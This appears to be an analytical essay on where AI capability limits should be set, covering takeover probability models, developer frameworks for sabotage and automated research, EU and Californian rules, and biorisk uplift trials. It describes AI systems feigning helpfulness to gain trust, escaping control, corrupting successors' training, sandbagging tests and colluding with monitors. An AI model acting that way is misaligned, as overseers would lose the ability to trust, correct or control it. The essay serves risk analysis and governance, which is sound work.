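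The commenter then asked what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of a takeover below 25% if no other country could build powerful AI. The commenter argued that China could eventually develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground, so either delaying China had to count as preventing a takeover, or "plausible" had to cover some extremely costly measures. Greenblatt replied that he meant delay to count. He was trying to identify the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

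The revised definition is better because it compares the AI with how fast human institutions can react. A government that can inspect and shut down a data centre within a week can stop systems that would defeat a government that needs a year. But Greenblatt did not say how long a delay has to last. Very few systems are takeover-capable if a month is enough, while the China case arises again if the delay has to last for decades.

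The commenter also proposed replacing the single definition with direct tests for two events that people have reason to fear. Each test compares the chance of an AI-assisted takeover in two imagined futures.

| Event | Safer future | Riskier future |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | AI projects immediately become secure enough to protect all their future models | Thieves take the current weights, and the projects then become just as secure |
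| Uncontrolled power-seeking | AI projects immediately gain enough judgement about power-seeking to stop deploying models that do more harm than good | They gain the same judgement six months later |

The event counts as catastrophic if the safer future has significantly less risk. The commenter suggested at least a twofold difference. Both theft futures include good security later on. Otherwise, stealing today's model might seem to make little difference, because thieves would soon steal a better one anyway. For a similar reason, the other test concerns judgement about deployment rather than skill at controlling AI. One way to lose is to have no AI that is both competitive and trustworthy, and so have to choose between deploying a dangerous system and falling behind somebody who does. If the test assumed developers could make every model safe, it would leave out that danger.

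However, a test that requires the risk of takeover to double becomes harder to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. A theft that raises the risk from 5% to 12% counts as catastrophic, but one that raises it from 40% to 47% doesn't, even though both add seven percentage points. If the risk is already above 50%, no theft can count as catastrophic, because the risk cannot double. A threshold set at a fixed number of percentage points might work better.

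Greenblatt had rejected definitions of this kind because he found them even harder to think about. That is understandable, since each one requires forecasting two futures. Their advantage is that they address how much worse things would get if somebody stole a particular model or if it acted without control, which a developer needs to know.

### The limit as a chance of success

Carlsmith's condition and the core of Greenblatt's first definition can both be written as a probability:

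> T = the chance that a takeover would succeed if the AI systems tried, given their capability C and the countermeasures M
>
> The systems are past the takeover limit when T ≥ t, where t is the highest chance that people are prepared to accept

The overall risk of takeover is lower than T because the systems may never try. It is roughly the chance that they try multiplied by T. For example, if there is a 5% chance that they try and T is 20%, the risk is 1%. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of takeover between 7% and 75%, depending on how much effort goes into safety. These are estimates of the overall risk, not of T, because they reflect what the systems might want as well as what they could do.

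People still have to choose t. Greenblatt's 25% may be useful for marking a stage in the development of AI, but it would be a reckless safety limit, since it would allow a system with a 24% chance of defeating humanity. Carlsmith's "non-trivial" suggests a much lower limit, but he gives no figure. The examples here use 1%.

Suppose a takeover has three stages, and the AI systems must succeed at each to reach the next. A developer starts with strict monitoring as a countermeasure, but then cuts the monitoring staff and lets its AI change important code with little human review.

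| Stage | Chance with strict monitoring | Chance after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the developer's control | 10% | 40% |
| After escaping, gather resources without anyone noticing | 10% | 30% |
| With those resources, overcome human resistance | 10% | 10% |
| **T (all three)** | **0.1%** | **1.2%** |

The AI is the same in both columns, but it was below the 1% limit before the cuts and is above it afterwards. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a model at 88 would be just below a takeover limit of 90, but above the limit if the cuts lowered it to, say, 85. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, could therefore correctly find that it is below the limit, and the same model could be above the limit a year later.

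Countermeasures can weaken without anyone deciding to cut them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI seeking power might be to do nothing but be helpful, honest and harmless while people gave it more and more responsibility, until it was writing everyone's code and people had learned to trust it. People would be improving the AI's chances of gaining power for it, and its good behaviour would give them no reason to stop.

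Multiplying the chances at each stage also makes it easy to underestimate T. Suppose testers think it equally likely that an AI has a 20% chance of success at each of three stages or almost no chance at any. Its average chance at each stage is 10%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.1%. But an AI with a 20% chance at each stage would get through all three 0.8% of the time, and the testers think there is a 50% chance that they have such an AI, so the correct figure is 0.4%. The skills that would get an AI past one barrier would probably help it past the next, so adding barriers may protect people less than multiplying the averages would imply.

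### Why put the limit here

The best reason to treat takeover capability as the upper limit is that people could not recover from a successful takeover. Karnofsky points out that human civilisation came through the world wars without seeming close to collapse, and that very few things have a serious chance of bringing it down for good. Suppose a terrible misuse attack and a takeover each have a 1% chance of happening in any year. Over a century, each has a 63% chance of happening at least once. The survivors of a misuse attack could rebuild, improve their defences and change the rules, but after a takeover humanity would have lost control and nobody could correct the mistake.

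The usual misuse safeguards also do little to prevent takeover, because refusal training, classifiers and account bans all act on what users ask for. An AI pursuing its own aims doesn't need a user, and it may have its best opportunities inside the company that built it, where it could be writing code and running experiments months before release. Tight security around the weights helps more, but it is mainly meant to prevent theft, not to restrain an AI that the developer is already using.

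Society has other ways to contain misuse. 80,000 Hours describes two that Anthropic has developed: classifiers that make jailbreaking much harder, and Clio, a system that tracks how people use its models while preserving their privacy. Carlsmith lists defences against biological weapons, including cheap rapid tests, better disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccines and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air. He has rogue AI in mind, but these defences would work just as well against a human terrorist.

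Misuse and takeover also differ in who can help with the defence. Karnofsky says that, historically, the side with 90% of the resources has usually won. Against a terrorist group, nearly all people and AI systems are on the side of the defence, although one successful release of a contagious pathogen could still kill millions. In a coordinated takeover, the AI systems that people would rely on for defence might be part of the attack. Stronger AI can therefore be expected to help contain misuse, but it cannot be counted on to help against other AI.

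Finally, a developer that stopped at the lower misuse limit would give up the AI labour that might make later systems safe, along with any other benefits of more capable systems.

### Braking in time

A limit set at the point where AI could defeat humanity is dangerous if nobody stops before reaching it. Carlsmith himself thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards that point while promising to stop at the last second. Efforts to stop may not work in time, and by then investment, rivalry and expectations will have given the race momentum.

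He also questions whether people have a fixed amount of restraint that they should save for the best moment. Restraint may be more like a skill that improves with practice. Countries and companies that had already agreed on small pauses would know each other's negotiators, have inspection systems in place and find a larger pause easier to imagine. If so, waiting for the sweet spot would leave them less able to stop when they reached it.

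Developers should keep the takeover limit as the definition of danger but stop well short of it. Suppose the limit is 90, developers may underestimate a model's capability by up to 10 points, and a single training run can add up to 15. To be sure that a model does not exceed 90, a developer must start the last run at an estimated capability of 65 or lower. If training runs begin to bring larger gains, that starting point must be lower still. Without this margin, a developer could cross the limit before finding out where it was.

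### Mass killing below the limit

A system can be far below the takeover limit and still help someone kill a million people. If the takeover limit were the only limit, a developer could release such a system to anyone.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a broader version of this point. He argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than the possibility that a rogue system escapes control. He thinks the focus on rogue AI has led people who find a rogue system implausible to wrongly dismiss the whole risk, and has led others to do well-meant alignment work, much of which brings catastrophic capabilities closer.

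His argument also weakens the argument from irreversibility. If AI eventually lets a small group make a weapon that could end humanity, such misuse would be as permanent as takeover. Irreversibility is then a reason to treat takeover more seriously than most misuse, but not more seriously than the worst misuse.

Supporters of the takeover limit can answer most of these objections by using both limits for different purposes. Reaching the misuse limit would trigger safeguards, and the takeover limit would be the ceiling on capability. This works only as long as the safeguards are effective. Where they fail, as they do when a model's weights are published, the misuse limit becomes the ceiling, and AI may reach it long before it could take over.

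### Capability as one quantity

The scale from 0 to 100 and Carlsmith's diagrams both treat capability as a single quantity. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay named John called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model as long as people remember that it is one. He was more critical of the idea of a single highest level of capability that a developer can safely deploy. That level might assume that the company does everything right, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field. Or it might allow for the mistakes that real organisations make, in which case it would be much lower. The level also differs between developers, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

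Carlsmith replied that he had noted several of these complications in an earlier essay. He had tried more complicated versions of his model and decided against them, because any model involves a trade-off between simplicity and subtlety. He still found it natural to think of risk as rising with capability, and of safety as having to keep up.

That is a fair defence of a diagram, but a developer that sets a limit with a single score could make a serious mistake. Take the three stages of a takeover again, and compare two models:

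| | Escape | Gather resources unnoticed | Overcome resistance | Average | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |

Model B is about twelve times as likely as Model A to take over, because it has no serious weakness. Model A might still look more alarming in tests, since it has the higher average and is much better at escaping. Modest gains in Model A's weak areas would greatly raise its chance of takeover, while further gains in its ability to escape would have little effect.

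The formula for T can accommodate this if C is a list of abilities instead of a single number. The limit is then the set of all combinations of abilities at which T reaches t. The formula also covers John's point about companies. A careless developer has weaker countermeasures, so the same model can be below the limit at one company and above it at another.

A rogue AI poses more overall risk than a well-behaved one of equal ability, so another commenter proposed adding the AI's alignment to the diagram as a separate axis. But T excludes alignment because people may be badly wrong about what an AI wants, and below the takeover limit they can survive that mistake.

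## Thresholds between the two: sabotage and automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta set thresholds for AI that acts on its own or speeds up AI research. These thresholds all come before the takeover limit, at abilities that might later lead to a takeover.

An intermediate threshold is a compromise between the misuse and takeover definitions of danger. It gives earlier warning than the takeover limit, and it can catch a model that is getting better at evading its overseers, which a misuse threshold might miss. But a model can cross it and still be many steps from a takeover. Crossing it establishes only some of the steps a takeover requires, and the rest are assumptions.

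### Sabotage

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies when people rely heavily on a system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system, if directed toward sabotage, could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Sabotage here means damaging the work people have entrusted to the system, generally without their noticing.

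Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies. A model used there could influence how the company trains its next models and distort the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. The threshold might later apply to government systems too.

This threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. The same model might cross it at a company where it writes most of the code but fall well short at a university that uses it to summarise papers. The countermeasures that affect the takeover limit are therefore partly built into the threshold.

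| Step towards takeover | Established or assumed |
|---|---|
| A developer relies on the model and gives it wide access | Established by crossing the threshold |
| The model could secretly corrupt the training or testing of its successors | Established only as plausible |
| The model is disposed to do so | Assumed |
| It tries, and nobody notices in time | Assumed |
| A successor ends up with harmful aims that its developer misses | Assumed |
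| That successor is past the takeover limit, tries to take over and succeeds | Assumed |

Whether this threshold comes before the takeover limit depends on how one defines the limit. Suppose a model would have a 20% chance of planting its own aims in a successor if it tried, and that successor would then have a 25% chance of taking over. The first model could not defeat anyone by itself, but it would have a 5% chance of causing a takeover. That puts it past a limit of 1% if T includes indirect routes, as Greenblatt's first definition did, but far below the limit if T covers only what the model could do itself.

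Anthropic began assessing this risk before its policy required it to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice report on the models the company had deployed by that summer. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

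Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) defends that rating with eight claims. One claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, concerns ability. Most of the others concern what the models are disposed to do, or whether Anthropic would catch them. For example, the report argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

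Anthropic's policy allows a simple case based on the limits of a model's abilities while the risk is only plausible, and calls for evidence about the model's dispositions later. The August case already includes a good deal of this later evidence. A safety case that relies on dispositions loses some of the protection that a model's limited abilities provide, possibly well before any model could take over.

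### Automated AI research

A model that does AI research well could speed up the arrival of dangerous models, even if it isn't dangerous itself, leaving less time to prepare for them. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration could bring new risks, including risks to human control of the AI, faster than its oversight could identify and deal with them. Google treats automated AI research as a factor that could worsen other risks, because it may reduce society's ability to manage AI.

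Anthropic's threshold formally covers any field in which fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, which probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also lead to rapid progress in all the other fields.

A company can meet Anthropic's threshold in two ways. One is the replacement test, which it meets if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times what those employees cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that did the same work for $5 billion would count.

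The acceleration test requires that Anthropic see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has seen sustained under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

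Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple the computing power they use in a year and also triple the efficiency of their algorithms. Together these gains are worth nine times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a ninefold "effective scaleup". A second such year multiplies the result by nine again, so doubling the rate produces an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general:

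> Gain in one year at *k* times the normal rate = 9<sup>*k*</sup>

| Rate of progress | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold |
| 1.5 times normal | 27-fold |
| Double | 81-fold |
| Five times normal | about 59,000-fold |

AI may speed up algorithmic progress more than growth in computing power, because new data centres still have to be built. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to produce the 81-fold gain, which would normally take three years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the total gain is 27-fold, well short of the threshold. Anthropic similarly warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

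In July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but stays at the old rate with them. AI is then doubling the pace of research, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. The company says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that improves the next generation even faster, and admits that this has been hard to define. The choice is reasonable for a threshold about speed, but a company in that position would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand less and less of how it makes its models. Only the sabotage threshold would cover that danger.

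OpenAI's two levels for self-improvement are far apart. A model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks.

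OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. The companies use different baselines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but progress could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still short of OpenAI's. OpenAI calls its superhuman scientist a "leading indicator" and the fivefold speed a "lagging" one, since nobody can observe several months of faster progress until they are over.

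Google's 2025 framework has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither level as reached. Google may judge these levels partly by how fast its own research is moving. For misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, but it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

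Crossing any of these thresholds shows, or at least predicts, that AI research is moving quickly. For this to lead to takeover, the acceleration has to continue without shortages of computing power or good ideas, and some later system has to pass the takeover limit before countermeasures are ready. That system also has to have gaining power as a goal, try to take it and succeed.

Whether countermeasures are ready in time depends on whether AI speeds up work on them as well as on capabilities. Suppose a developer's best model is at 70 on the invented scale, the takeover limit is 90, and progress is normally five points a year. The developer has four years to prepare. If progress doubles, it has only two, and protections that take three years to build will be finished too late. But if AI also doubles the speed of work on protections, they will take 18 months and be ready in time. A developer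 that has crossed the threshold can therefore make itself safer by moving AI labour from capabilities to protection, even if the overall pace of research stays the same.

Automated research also differs from weapons in that developers are trying to achieve it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists among the company's goals building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement loop. A developer can remove a model's knowledge of pathogens with little harm to its business, but removing the model's ability to do AI research would mean abandoning one of the developer's main aims.

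### How Anthropic met its own threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. In a document published a day earlier, the company had said that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

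It is sensible for a threshold to count expected acceleration, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that caused it is over and a safety decision may come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

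Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and that its redactions kept METR from communicating some of the company's forecasts. Outside checks matter because Anthropic's reasoning has had gaps before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

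Until February 2026, Anthropic also had an earlier threshold for AI research, lower than the one it met. A model would cross it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without the threshold, which removed the obligation just as models were getting close to triggering it. Anthropic did not abandon the analysis, however, and published a report on the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6.

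### Instrumental reasoning

Google's levels for instrumental reasoning come closest to measuring whether a model could escape oversight. Instrumental reasoning is working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. For a model with unintended goals, those steps might include hiding its goals.

At level 1, a model knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough to get round basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further protections. At level 2, Google cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's writing, including its working notes. Google suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning for level 1. By definition, that is not enough at level 2, and Google left the response to level 2 to future research.

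Better monitoring could bring a model back below level 2 without making it less capable. A model could also reach that level if it began to reason in a form people could not read, even if its other abilities stayed the same.

A model that reaches these levels might be able to hide, but that is little evidence that it would take over. It would also need to have aims worth hiding, acquire resources and overcome human resistance. Model A in the earlier comparison had a 90% chance of escaping but only a 0.2% chance of taking over. Stealth matters more for the other thresholds, because a model that can hide its abilities can make every other test unreliable.

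OpenAI addresses similar problems in its research categories. One is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI promises either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real abilities. Another category, "undermining safeguards", includes deceiving overseers and colluding with the AI models meant to monitor them. If OpenAI finds this in a model that is High or Critical in any tracked area, it must show that its case for the safeguards is still valid despite this behavior. A model that was good at undermining safeguards but below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would not trigger this requirement.

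### What developers promise to do

The thresholds are fairly similar across companies, but the responses are not.

| Threshold | What the developer promises | Does it promise to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sabotage | To report on the model's abilities and dispositions, its own monitoring and the overall risk | No |
| Anthropic, automated research | Security projects, monitoring of its own AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | Only in certain competitive situations |
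| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Stronger security | No |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Yes, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, AI research (2025) | Security for the weights, and protections before outside release or large-scale internal use | No |
| Google, instrumental reasoning (2025) | Nothing binding | No |

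OpenAI makes the firmest promise, but it applies only at the most distant threshold. At its High level, OpenAI requires only better security, which does little about a model already running inside the company. Google requires its protections for large-scale internal use, where automated research would take place, but not for further development. Google has since set conditions for accepting the risk from stealthy models.

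An assessment of developers' frameworks from December 2025 found their mitigations for loss of control vastly underdeveloped. At the time, Google's misalignment levels had no binding rules and OpenAI's research categories had no thresholds, which supports that finding. The criticism is less true since Anthropic's regular risk reports and Google's new conditions were introduced in 2026. But much of what developers have added is analysis and monitoring, which is different from knowing how to control a model that tries to escape.

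### Anthropic's plans and its advice to others

At both of its thresholds, Anthropic's own plans fall short of what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Describe the risk and its monitoring in regular reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research; log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs; assess alignment systematically; become better at finding jailbreaks than its outside testers; publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

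The plans mostly list activities rather than the results that the recommendations call for, so Anthropic could complete every activity and still have a model that a foreign government could steal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished one activity in October 2026, having built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with its outside testers' results on biological weapons. This system helps against misuse but does little about a model with aims of its own.

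Under the recommended standard for automated research, controls on insiders should cover everyone up to the chief executive. Developers should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment by the time this standard applies.

Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant rivals can make such arguments, it will wait until it matches or exceeds their protections. Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing then, but it has not promised to.

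GovAI worried that dropping the old commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It still thought honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that it had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean burdensome safeguards or a halt. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met early, under a policy that attached a relatively light burden to doing so, which fits that analysis. GovAI suggested that the company could have promised more with little difficulty, for example minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

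At the time of the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also proposed laws with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The delay and the waiting period address automated research more directly than most of the plan in Anthropic's policy does, but they are voluntary steps that the policy did not require.

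### Loss of control in the EU Code and Californian law

European and Californian rules cover loss of control as well as misuse. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A signatory therefore cannot omit loss of control from its framework on the grounds that misuse is easier to measure. But each company defines its own risk tiers, so the Code does not specify what level of capability is too high.

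California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must explain how they manage such risks from the models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

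The requirement for a single incident suits misuse better than sabotage. A pathogen release has a date and a death toll, but a model that quietly corrupted its successor's training might harm nobody for years, and investigators would have to trace the eventual disaster back to it. The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to subvert their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody has been harmed.

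Neither the Code nor the Californian law sets a threshold at the ability to take over. Of the four companies' frameworks, OpenAI's comes closest to setting a limit on capability, with a temporary halt at Critical self-improvement. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer sets out requirements for levels beyond the next one. Anthropic has now met its threshold for automated research, so its policy contains no higher threshold for AI research between that level and a system that could defeat humanity.

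## Whether either limit can be measured

Developers set more thresholds for misuse partly because they find misuse easier to test for than AI acting on its own. But researchers have run several trials of how much AI helps people with tasks related to biological weapons, and they still cannot say whether the models involved were past the misuse limit. Testers can also measure takeover ability to some extent, since they can sometimes show that an AI system is too weak to succeed at a takeover.

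### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually people with little laboratory experience, and divide them into groups at random. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. The control group can use the internet but no AI, and another group can use both. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Researchers often switch off some or all of the model's safeguards to measure how much it would help an attacker who had got past them.

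Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, a safer one that calls for similar skills. Participants might answer difficult questions about viruses, write a plan for experts to grade, or do laboratory work with harmless materials.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting the result as an uplift ratio:

> U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

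If 4% of the control group and 20% of the AI group succeed, U is 5, the ratio of the two rates. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the AI alone. If it does as well alone as people do with it, those people may just be passing on its answers. If it does better alone, they aren't using its full capability.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how hard the task is. When the control group already scores 50%, U cannot exceed 2, however good the model is. When everyone in the control group fails and somebody with AI succeeds, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made people capable of something new, and would scrutinize that model most closely. But in a small trial, one lucky participant could make the ratio infinite.

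### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Early trials found little uplift. In one trial that Vaccaro and colleagues list, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and U was 0.94. In another, OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to making a biological threat, and U was 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant. Both trials used models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

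By May 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models.

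U was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, 1.7 for the smaller Sonnet 4, and 1.5 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Only the Opus 4 result was statistically significant. The plans people wrote with Opus 4 also had far fewer critical failures than the control group's.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it could no longer do for Opus 4. Anthropic therefore used the trial as part of a case for caution and never claimed that the trial proved Opus 4 dangerous.

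That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic's earlier report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a U of 2.1, but the same model's ratio was only 1.5 in the Opus 4 trial. If one model's figure can change that much between two trials with similar tasks, the 2.5 for Opus 4 is a rough estimate too.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Researchers published two larger studies in February 2026, and they leave very different impressions.

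In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

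Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Measured as the ratio of the two accuracies, U is roughly 3.5. On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison with experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices left much of the available help unused.

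AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. AI could probably have helped participants find that paper if they had not been given it. Uplift therefore depends on what the control group has to start with, as well as on the model.

AI helped much less in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which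 materials to use.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. They put a 95% probability on the true figure being between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

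The range is so wide because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was still informative about large effects, though it provided almost no information about an improvement as small as 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan a trial around the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. Hong's upper bound of 2.62 makes a fivefold effect on a typical task very unlikely, at least for these novices and these models.

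Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Side by side, the three main trials suggest that measured uplift shrinks as the task gets closer to a real attack:

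| Trial | Participants | Proxy task | Approximate U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, for Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 1.4 |

A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the first and last of these trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, but no one can be sure because the trials also differed in their participants, their scoring and the starting levels of their control groups.

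The evidence so far also doesn't show that the need for hands-on skill will always stop novices. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no uplift, but everyone, with or without AI, did surprisingly well at the basic procedures. Hong and colleagues likewise found that people without AI grew cells more successfully than expected. Assembling DNA and producing the virus stopped most of them.

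### Why the trials have not located the limit

If U can be 3.5 or 1.4 depending on the proxy task, the choice of task largely determines how dangerous a model looks. Even the laboratory trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. A model that multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four necessary stages would multiply the overall chance by about 3.8, but only by 1.4 if it helped at just one stage. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for the stages the trial left out.

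Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing proxies more systematically. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as the expertise, time and materials they require, and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They would then extrapolate only to tasks close to those they have tested. This would be better than choosing tasks by intuition. But researchers can check these predictions only on tasks that are safe enough to run, so they would still have to judge how well results from the most realistic safe task apply to a real attack.

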